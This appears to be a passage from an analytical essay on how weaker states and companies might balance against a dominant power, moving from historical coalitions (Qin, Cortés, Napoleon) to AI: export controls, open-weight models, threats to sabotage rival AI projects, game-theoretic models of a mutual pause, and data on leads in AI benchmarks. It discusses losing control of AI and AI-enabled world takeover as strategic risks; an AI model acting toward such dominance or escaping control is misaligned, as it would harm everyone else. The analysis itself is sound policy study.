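Qin's rivals also united against the wrong state. In 288 BC, the rulers of Qin and Qi were known as the lords of the west and the east. Four years later, Qin joined Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan in an attack that ruined Qi. Until then, Qi had often led resistance to ambitious states, and had led two of the coalitions that succeeded against Qin. Afterwards it was mostly neutral, staying out of the last three coalitions and giving no effective help while Qin conquered the other five states.

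Qi thinks the other states punished Wei and the state of Qi more severely because both had tried to annex a major state outright, which broke an accepted rule of the time. At first, Qin usually took only some land from the states it defeated. It made separate agreements with members of coalitions, and it befriended distant states while it attacked nearby ones. States that lost land to Qin often tried to make up for it by taking land from others. In 251 BC, for example, Yan attacked Zhao, which Qin had badly weakened.

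The numbers support the theory about annexation only weakly. Coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases in which their opponent had tried to annex a large state, and in three of the other six. That difference could easily be chance. Qin had also made far-reaching reforms that let it raise larger armies, and a weaker state with the same diplomacy might have failed. The clearer lesson is that a leader can survive its rivals' coalitions if they are temporary and its own gains last.

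### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

A leader's opponents may already be divided. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had roughly 500 soldiers, some horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire could raise tens of thousands of warriors, but many of its subjects resented paying tribute. It had also fought for decades against the Tlaxcalans, whose independent territory it surrounded, and its blockade had deprived them of salt and cotton.

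The Tlaxcalans at first fought Cortés. They killed some of his men but couldn't destroy his force, and after a few weeks they became his allies. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors, many wounded, retreated to Tlaxcala.

The Tlaxcalans could probably have finished off the Spaniards. Aztec envoys proposed peace and an alliance against Cortés, and a young Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept. The other leaders refused. They had little reason to believe the Aztecs would keep their promises once the Spaniards were dead, whereas Cortés offered them a share of the spoils and favourable treatment.

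In 1521 Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. A smallpox epidemic had already killed many of the city's defenders, including the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. The city fell in August, and over the following years Spain took control of most of the region. His Tlaxcalan allies kept some self-government and other privileges, but they became subjects of the Spanish king.

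Spanish steel, horses and ships gave Cortés important advantages, but his defeat in 1520 suggests they weren't enough without allies. The peoples of central Mexico together could almost certainly have destroyed his small force. Spain could have sent other expeditions, and the epidemic would still have come, so even a united Mexico might have fallen later.

The Tlaxcalans' choice made sense given what they knew. The Aztecs were close and had threatened them for generations, while the Spaniards were few and far from home. By Walt's standard, the Tlaxcalans were balancing against a threat. But they couldn't see how powerful the state behind Cortés was, and their alliance against the local leader helped a much stronger newcomer replace it.

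Leaders can also divide a coalition deliberately. In the earlier example with five states, submission was worth 4, and a state would resist if the chance that the others would resist was above 40%. If the leader offers one state trade or protection that raises the value of submission to 6, that state's threshold rises to 60%. The leader only needs to win over one state, because the other four can't succeed without it. Cortés had to make good offers to the Tlaxcalans, but he didn't have to offer the Aztecs anything.

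### What a successful coalition needs

A coalition has the best chance if its members recognise the danger while they are still clearly stronger than the leader. When Germany moved troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France and Britain together had stronger armed forces but did not use them. By the summer of 1940, Germany had defeated France. Acting early is politically difficult because governments have to justify definite sacrifices to prevent a war that might never happen.

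The members of a coalition also have to fear the leader more than they fear each other. From 1939 to 1941 the Soviet Union supplied Germany with oil and grain, and the British government distrusted both countries. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union gave the British and Soviet governments a common interest in defeating Germany, and they became allies within weeks.

Shared fear may not last until the war is won, so partners also need commitments with a penalty for breaking them. Austria and Prussia both contributed troops to Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 and turned against him after it failed. In the Treaty of Chaumont in 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised not to make a separate peace. Each agreed to keep 150,000 soldiers in the field, and Britain agreed to pay its allies £5 million that year. Each government could therefore check whether the others were doing their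 share, and Britain could withhold money from an ally that stopped fighting. The allies defeated Napoleon within weeks, and again when he returned in 1815.

Even committed allies can waste much of their strength by failing to coordinate. In the First World War, Britain and France fought together for more than three and a half years before they appointed a general, Ferdinand Foch, to coordinate their armies on the Western Front. They did so in March 1918, after a German offensive threatened to separate those armies. A coalition against a rapidly growing leader would need to coordinate sooner.

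This preparation is useless if the leader can defeat the members before they are ready. In October 1805, Napoleon surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm, in southern Germany, and forced it to surrender before its Russian allies arrived. Suppose a leader with 40% of the world's resources faces six states with 10% each and can use half the resources of any state it conquers.

| States conquered | Leader's usable resources | Remaining states' resources | Share they must pool to match the leader |
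|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | More than they have |

The leader needs to win only two separate wars before the remaining states can no longer match it. If it sees a coalition forming, it has a reason to attack immediately, as some Americans urged their government to do to the Soviet Union when only the US had nuclear weapons. A coalition is much safer if at least some of its members could retaliate after a surprise attack, or if the leader depends on supplies that they could cut off at once. Otherwise its members may have to prepare in secret, which makes it harder for them to convince each other that they will fight.

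## What weaker actors can do against a leader in AI

Most countries that worry about a leader in AI today get their best AI from that leader's companies, whereas the countries that defeated Napoleon had their own armies and could make their own guns. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club* from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

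Weaker actors could build a rival system together, withhold something the leader needs, rely on models that anyone can download, threaten to disrupt a bid for dominance, or negotiate a halt. How urgently they need any of these depends partly on whether the leader would cut them off.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*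 (2026) reports that it applied to citizens of allied countries too. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models, or get past their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could also find them.

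In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The government also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

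The interruption lasted less than three weeks and ended after talks between an American company and the American government. A foreign ministry that relied on Mythos for its cyber defence would have had to wait for the two to agree.

This is only modest evidence that the United States would exclude its allies for long. It was worried about misuse, and the ban also hurt American customers. But that harm would be much smaller next time if AI companies could reliably check nationality.

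### Where a coalition has leverage

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026, for the Carnegie Endowment) describes four possible futures for *middle powers*, states with real economic or technical weight that are not superpowers, such as India, Japan, France and Canada. The futures differ in how fast the best AI improves and in the *frontier premium*, the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Fast progress with a large gap is called "Chokepoint World". The table below matches the other three names to the futures they seem to describe, and adds a judgement about what a coalition could do in each.

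| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What a coalition could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Withhold parts the leader needs; a joint rival system would probably come too late |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Withhold parts, or build a rival system while the best AI improves slowly |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Use cheap alternatives, if members can adopt them quickly enough |
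| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap alternatives, with more time to adopt them |

Middle powers need leverage most in Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one or a few companies have learned to prevent distillation and protect their secrets, so others can't copy their AI. The United States still leads in chip production, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. The United States then has both a reason and the ability to ration access to AI, even among allies. A coalition that supplied essential equipment could bargain for a share, but a coalition of customers alone would have little to offer.

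When the leader is only slightly ahead, its threat to cut off access is much weaker, because customers can switch to something nearly as good. A coalition of weaker actors then has less need for leverage over access, though it may still want to limit the leader's military power.

Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two variables are connected. If AI improves mainly through more computing power, progress may be fast and favour the country with the most hardware. A government that prepares for cheap alternatives could therefore find itself in Chokepoint World a few years later. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That claim is too strong, since suppliers could still interrupt the leader's hardware supply and rivals could still steal its models. But leverage that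 works now may not work after those bottlenecks are automated.

### Building a rival system together

ECFR proposes a club of AI middle powers that would include the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research and share computing power. A country might pay to use European data centres, for example, and let Europeans use its own in return. The club would also pursue methods the leaders have neglected, such as AI for robots, in the hope of a breakthrough that would make advanced AI cheaper to develop.

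Together, these economies produce very roughly $40 trillion a year, so 1% of their output is about $400 billion. The four largest American spenders planned $650 billion for 2026, but much of that pays for serving customers. The club could therefore afford a serious attempt. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the superpowers alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

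Moving quickly enough is harder. Suppose matching the best system costs $20 billion today, and a club needs three years to negotiate and build. If that cost rises by 20% a year, the club will need about $35 billion. If it doubles every year, the club will need $160 billion. Airbus, probably the most successful European attempt to pool an industry against an American leader, began in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

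A joint project also needs chips. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the United States could restrict their export to the club much as it restricted Anthropic's models. Besides pooling money, the club would need either its own chip designs or a way to deter such restrictions.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that middle powers were never going to win the race to build the best AI, and should concentrate on adapting AI to their governments and economies. Ding's history of general-purpose technologies gives some support to this advice. But the advice assumes that middle powers will keep access to good AI or find the alternatives good enough.

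In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together against coercion by the great powers. The main European commitments that ECFR describes predate the speech. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "AI gigafactories", data centres that would hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. This is less than a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. In November 2025, France and Germany announced their Frontier AI Initiative, backed by 30 leading researchers, to raise public and private money for AI breakthroughs.

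As of October 2026, according to Winter-Levy, some governments wanted their own national models, others favoured joint projects or faster adoption, and many had "yet to make serious moves of any kind".

Companies that trail the leader can also pool their resources by merging or by sharing data centres. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but a merger puts the companies under a single management, which a group of governments would lack.

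### Whether allies can share research

Kokotajlo considered the objection that other projects would unite against a leader that kept its discoveries secret. They could share their own discoveries with each other but not with the leader. He replied that this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo. A trade bloc works through the separate decisions of millions of people, but AI research, in his view, depends much more on a few exceptional people talking face to face.

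The Manhattan Project suggests that allies can share even their most secret research if they bring their scientists together, but that the country hosting the project may later exclude the others. Britain had started its own atomic research first, and in 1943 it agreed to join efforts with the United States and Canada. British scientists moved to Los Alamos and other American sites, where they could talk with their colleagues face to face. But in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

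In Kokotajlo's own model, rivals also need less cooperation to pass the leader than his reply suggests. Suppose again that the leader has 100 secret ideas and each rival has 80. If just two rivals share all their secrets and none overlap, together they have 160. Even if half of the second rival's secrets duplicate the first's, they have 120, still more than the leader. Two companies in the same city might manage to share secrets more easily than ten governments could.

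AI research may also depend less on conversation than he assumed. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance of the best language models, and governments can pay for computing power jointly. They can also share a finished model, which is a file that runs wherever there is enough hardware, but the skill of improving it is harder to share.

Withholding research from the leader would be harder than sharing it. Research that scientists in ten countries can read is hard to keep from an eleventh country, especially if that country can hire them. A small alliance could keep its secrets better, but the leader would lose less by being excluded.

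### Controlling something the leader needs

A country without good AI can still hold back a leader if it controls something the leader can't replace. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialisation as one of four strategies, in which a state concentrates on one part of the supply chain, such as advanced components or chip manufacturing, until others depend on it. Winter-Levy considers such leverage valuable in almost every future. Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips use.

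China used such leverage in October 2025, when it announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products and weapons. Within weeks the United States and China agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have restricted many more Chinese companies. The threat worked because the United States couldn't quickly find other suppliers, but it gave Americans a reason to invest in domestic ones.

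A supplier's power depends on how quickly a cutoff would affect the leader. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, American companies would soon have fewer to install. But if the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, existing factories would keep producing chips for years. In both cases, the leader would keep the data centres it had already built.

Suppose a leader and a rival both double their computing power every year, and the rival has half as much. If suppliers cut off only the leader, the rival catches up in a year. But if the leader can reach a decisive advantage within six months using the hardware it already has, the cut-off comes too late. Similarly, in Sytsma's simulations, restricting the leader's hardware usually worked without an intelligence explosion but rarely worked during one. Suppliers in Chokepoint World would therefore have to use their leverage before progress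 became that fast.

The strongest objection is that suppliers depend on the leader too. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source developed in California. Taiwan, which has perhaps the greatest power over AI hardware, may be the least able to use it because it relies on American support against a possible Chinese invasion. A coalition could help by sharing the losses from American retaliation. If the United States imposed tariffs on the Netherlands, for example, other members could buy more Dutch goods or impose restrictions of their own.

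Forethought suggests a friendlier bargain, in which middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to the best AI and to new technologies, including military ones. It finds securing that access difficult, because it is unclear what a country such as Britain could do if the United States broke its promise. The United States would also need its allies less once it had beaten China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that a superpower that sees AI as a decisive military resource will try to keep it from third countries. A bargain that gives allies something lasting at each stage, such as advanced chips in their own data centres, would be safer for them than a promise to be kept after the race is over.

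### Relying on open models

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called *weights*, so that anyone can download and run the models. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. A country that ran its public services on such models could have kept those services running without interruption during the June restrictions.

Using open-weight models requires much less cooperation between countries than building a rival system. Any country with enough hardware to run a model can download it and adapt it to its own languages and laws. Companies that trail the leader have reason to publish weights, because a free model can win users and reduce what the leader can charge.

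But the country depends on other developers continuing to release open models. A developer that caught up with the leader might prefer to sell its model, and a government might forbid it to release one with dangerous abilities. Old copies would still work, but they would become less useful as the best systems improved. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a country that adopted them to depend less on the United States would depend on Chinese companies for new versions.

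Open models trail the best closed ones, and how much this matters depends on the task. A model that is a year behind may be good enough to translate documents or answer tax questions, but it may be of little help against an attacker whose newer model finds software flaws that the older one misses. Open models therefore protect a country much better against losing AI services than against a hostile leader.

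### Threatening to disrupt a bid for dominance

A rival that expects to lose the race could threaten to stop the leader from finishing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every superpower expected this, none would gain anything by trying to dominate the others, and they would rarely have to carry out the threat.

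A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is meant to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. States would have to be able to tell when a rival's project was becoming dangerous and to set it back. They would also have to make clear what would provoke them, so that ordinary AI research didn't start a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that states would be inclined to sabotage such projects anyway, and that the right measures could make this inclination a source of stability.

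Hendrycks and colleagues also use the argument against two alternatives, a government project to monopolise superintelligence and a voluntary moratorium. They argue that the project would alarm rivals and invite sabotage. They expect the moratorium to fail because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, or that cyberattacks would be enough to stop the research. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

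Sabotage is hard to time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government values avoiding domination by a rival at 100 and thinks sabotage carries a 10% risk of a war in which it would lose 300, for an expected loss of 30. Sabotage that is certain to work is worthwhile once the rival's chance of achieving dominance is above 30%, but if it works only half the time, that chance has to be above 60%. A government with unreliable means would therefore wait longer, possibly until it was too late, and its rival could foresee this and continue.

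A critique from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that deterrence fails altogether when the winner takes everything, because each side would be so afraid of losing that it would rush to launch an unsafe system before its rival did. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same fear to lead states to sabotage their rivals' projects instead. Their argument is stronger if sabotage is reliable, since a state would then gain nothing by racing. Otherwise, the Lowy Institute's prediction is more plausible, because a state that can't stop its rival can rely only on its own project.

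Most middle powers couldn't make this threat alone. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would have little defence against retaliation, and many middle powers rely on the United States for that protection. They would also suffer if a superpower carried out the threat and a war followed.

### Agreeing on a halt

Weaker actors could instead try to persuade the leader to stop if everyone else does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either race or pause to make their AI as safe as possible. In the model, even if both pause, one of them eventually wins by building superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

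A state gets 1 for a safe win and loses *C* in a catastrophe. If the other state wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the *winner's advantage*. The loser does as well as the winner when *W* = 0 and gets nothing when *W* = 1.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one secretly races, its chance of winning rises to about 82% (with a low level of uncertainty about the technology). Its expected result is:

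*0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)*

This is below 0.5 only if *C* is at least 1.59. The general condition for a state to keep pausing while its rival does is:

*C ≥ 5.18 × W × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1*

The table applies the model to two equally capable states. The last column comes from a similar condition for a state whose rival races.

| Winner's advantage | Cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause can hold | Cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced |
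|---|---|---|
| 1 (all or nothing) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.93 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.96 |

A pause becomes harder to maintain, but not impossible, as the prize approaches all or nothing. For a pause to hold at *W* = 1, both states must think that losing control would be more than one and a half times as bad as winning would be good. A government that considers human extinction far worse than defeat by its rival may not race, but one that sees no difference between them has a *C* of 0 and will race.

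Between the two thresholds, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the result depends on trust. In the model, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, only if they fear catastrophe too little. Many people who want to race think of the situation as this kind of dilemma.

The weaker state is usually the main obstacle to a mutual pause. Suppose the frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both paused, and the winner takes everything. The frontrunner would keep to the pause if *C* is at least 0.39, but the laggard would do so only if *C* is at least 2.79, because it would probably lose under a pause. If the frontrunner could credibly promise to share enough of the benefits to reduce the winner's advantage to 0.5, the laggard's threshold would fall to 0.89.

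The model doesn't include middle powers, but they could change the incentives it describes. A coalition that could defend itself against any winner would make winning less valuable to both superpowers, and the table shows that this makes a pause easier to keep. Suppliers could also punish cheating. If a state with a *C* of 0 raced secretly in an all-or-nothing contest between equals, it would gain about 0.2. If inspectors caught half of all attempts and only made the state pause again, cheating would still be worthwhile on average. It would stop being worthwhile if the state also lost more than 0.2 when caught, for instance because suppliers stopped selling it chips.

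The model assumes that each state chooses only once and that the race ends when one succeeds. It leaves out how states would verify a pause. According to the paper, more competitors would probably make a pause harder. The 15% risk is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers. If racing were safer than that, states would have to fear catastrophe more before they would pause.

### Whether a successful coalition becomes the winner

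Kokotajlo's other reply to the objection about coalitions was that a successful coalition is just another project. He added that almost everyone takes part in the world economy, but only a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI project.

He is right about a coalition that builds one system under one command. If such a project overtook the leader and then kept everyone else from developing AI, the result would be winner-take-all, even if twenty countries had paid for it. The members could reduce this danger if each kept a full copy of the model and enough hardware to run and improve it. No member could then be excluded as Britain was in 1946, but a thief could steal the model from any of twenty places.

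The reply doesn't apply to a coalition that only prevents someone else from winning. Countries that withhold chips from a leader, or run open models on their own computers, don't create a project that could dominate the world. The allies who defeated Napoleon remained separate powers, and in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Prussia and Russia.

It is less clear whether power would stay divided under a permanent halt, because someone has to enforce it. If an international agency had only inspectors and relied on its members' armies and export controls to punish violations, power would stay divided, but the members might fail to act. Kokotajlo imagines a more effective arrangement, in which a project with a well-behaved superintelligence helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. That would prevent anyone else from taking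 over the world, but whoever controlled the superintelligence would already have the power to do so.

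## How leads in AI have behaved so far

Weaker actors have more time to respond if the lead is small or keeps changing hands. The record of leads in advanced AI covers only a few years, but it is detailed enough to test some of the earlier arguments' predictions.

### Seventeen leading models from three companies

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. A plain average would be misleading because some tests are harder than others and many models have taken only some of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

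OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took first place. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in eight of those changes the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. The table uses the release dates in Epoch AI's later data, from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026.

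| Company | Times it took first place from another company | Days in first place | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The lead therefore looks much more stable when measured by company. OpenAI lost first place four times before June 2026 and regained it within 12 weeks each time. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead that June, OpenAI needed about three months to regain it with GPT-6 Astra. This resembles the earlier example of a leader that often loses first place but regains it quickly enough to be ahead four fifths of the time.

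Many of these changes were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, although a typical score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in the June edition of the index but 0.8 points behind it in the September edition. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as it adds new tests and models.

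The lead continued to change hands quickly in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on one index in late October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took the lead on a different index, by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 59 to Opus 5.5's 58. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

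These changes of lead are good evidence that a company can't stay ahead just by being first. Even the most important new method of the period, training models to reason at length, kept OpenAI in front for only about six and a half months before Google passed it. But the changes are weak evidence that power will stay spread across the world. All three companies that have led are American, and no newcomer has joined them at the top, although Meta and xAI have also spent heavily. If the US government took control of whichever company was ahead, the earlier changes of lead wouldn't matter to China.

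### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it measured how long ago that day's best open model would have matched the leading model, counting the two as matched unless the leader was clearly better. If the open model has to score higher than the former leader, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models don't seem to be closing the gap.

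The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend for hacking skills. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

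AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Later results suggest that open models didn't catch up quickly. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

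A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Open models can therefore give weaker actors some means of attack even while a leader stays ahead.

### How far behind China is

The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models is similar to the gap between closed and open ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months, but DeepSeek described its model as three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

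CAISI's method is a simple relative of Epoch AI's. It assumes that

*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

and then converts ability into points, so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A gap of eight months sounds small, but it is large for anyone who needs a difficult task done reliably.

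### DeepSeek-R1 and the export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to keep Chinese AI from catching up. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI calculated that R1 cost a thirtieth as much as o1. Investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips, and Nvidia, the main company that designs them, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

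DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding experiments and the price of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about a sixth as many calculations as training GPT-4, yet V3 scored about seven points higher on the index. Part of that reduction came from improvements that developers everywhere had made to their methods since GPT-4.

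DeepSeek's R1 showed that a capable developer could stay close to the leader with limited hardware, but this doesn't mean export controls were useless. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first version of the rules, and the United States didn't ban its sale to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

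If R1 had started a rapid convergence, later Chinese models should have been closer to the leader. The table shows four models that each had the highest score of any Chinese model at release. Each model's lag is the time between its release and that of the most recent former leader it beat.

| Model | Released | Points behind the leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 4 months |
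| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 5 months |

Chinese developers have kept pace with very fast progress but have not closed the gap with the leaders. Each of these lags was measured on the day a strong new Chinese model came out, when Chinese developers looked best.

Open models have become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration. Open models can also be very cheap. AISI paid about $85 to run Claude Opus 4.5 once through its simulated attack, and estimated that the same amount of text from DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

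It is hard to say how much the export controls have slowed China, because smugglers have evaded them and the US government has changed them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. A steady lag of several months could mean that the controls have kept China from catching up, or that they make little difference.

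### Computing power, capital and revenue

American and Chinese scores are much closer than the resources behind them. By mid-2025 the United States had roughly three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. The spending plans Brookings reported would widen this gap. The four largest American spenders planned an average of about $160 billion each for 2026, around nine times what Alibaba planned per year.

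Followers have made up for some of this by using hardware more efficiently and by distilling the leaders' models, though that may get harder as AI does more of the research.

Revenue matters because it could pay for the next round of hardware, as in Sytsma's reinvestment loop. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by August 2026. That is a tenth of what the four big American spenders planned to invest in 2026. AI is no longer a minor business, but it doesn't yet pay for its own expansion, because much of the revenue goes towards running models for customers.

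Recent price cuts suggest that no company has a secure monopoly. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that OpenAI released a mid-tier model in October at half the price of its predecessor. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges 20% less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the model it replaced. A company without close rivals would have less reason to cut prices, even if its costs were falling. Money and hardware are concentrating in a small group of companies and in one country, but not yet in a single company.

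### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest sign that a leader might pull away would be AI that greatly sped up its developer's own research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the result depends on the company's data and on how its models judged their own work.

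Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. These findings are compatible because, if AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the research to double the pace. If AI's share kept growing as it did between February and August, it would pass half within a year, and the remaining human work would then limit progress less and less.

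Cunningham and co-authors concluded in the same month that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. If it were, progress would keep producing further progress even if developers stopped adding people and chips. Developers are now adding enormous numbers of chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from AI's contribution to the research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check from outside the companies. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since. A straight line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026 gives a score of about 165 for early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. So the index shows one clear acceleration, which coincided with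 a new training method, but no further acceleration as AI took over more of the research.

An acceleration inside the companies could take months to appear in released models. The index may also be a poor guide to research ability in particular. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

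### Why public scores can mislead

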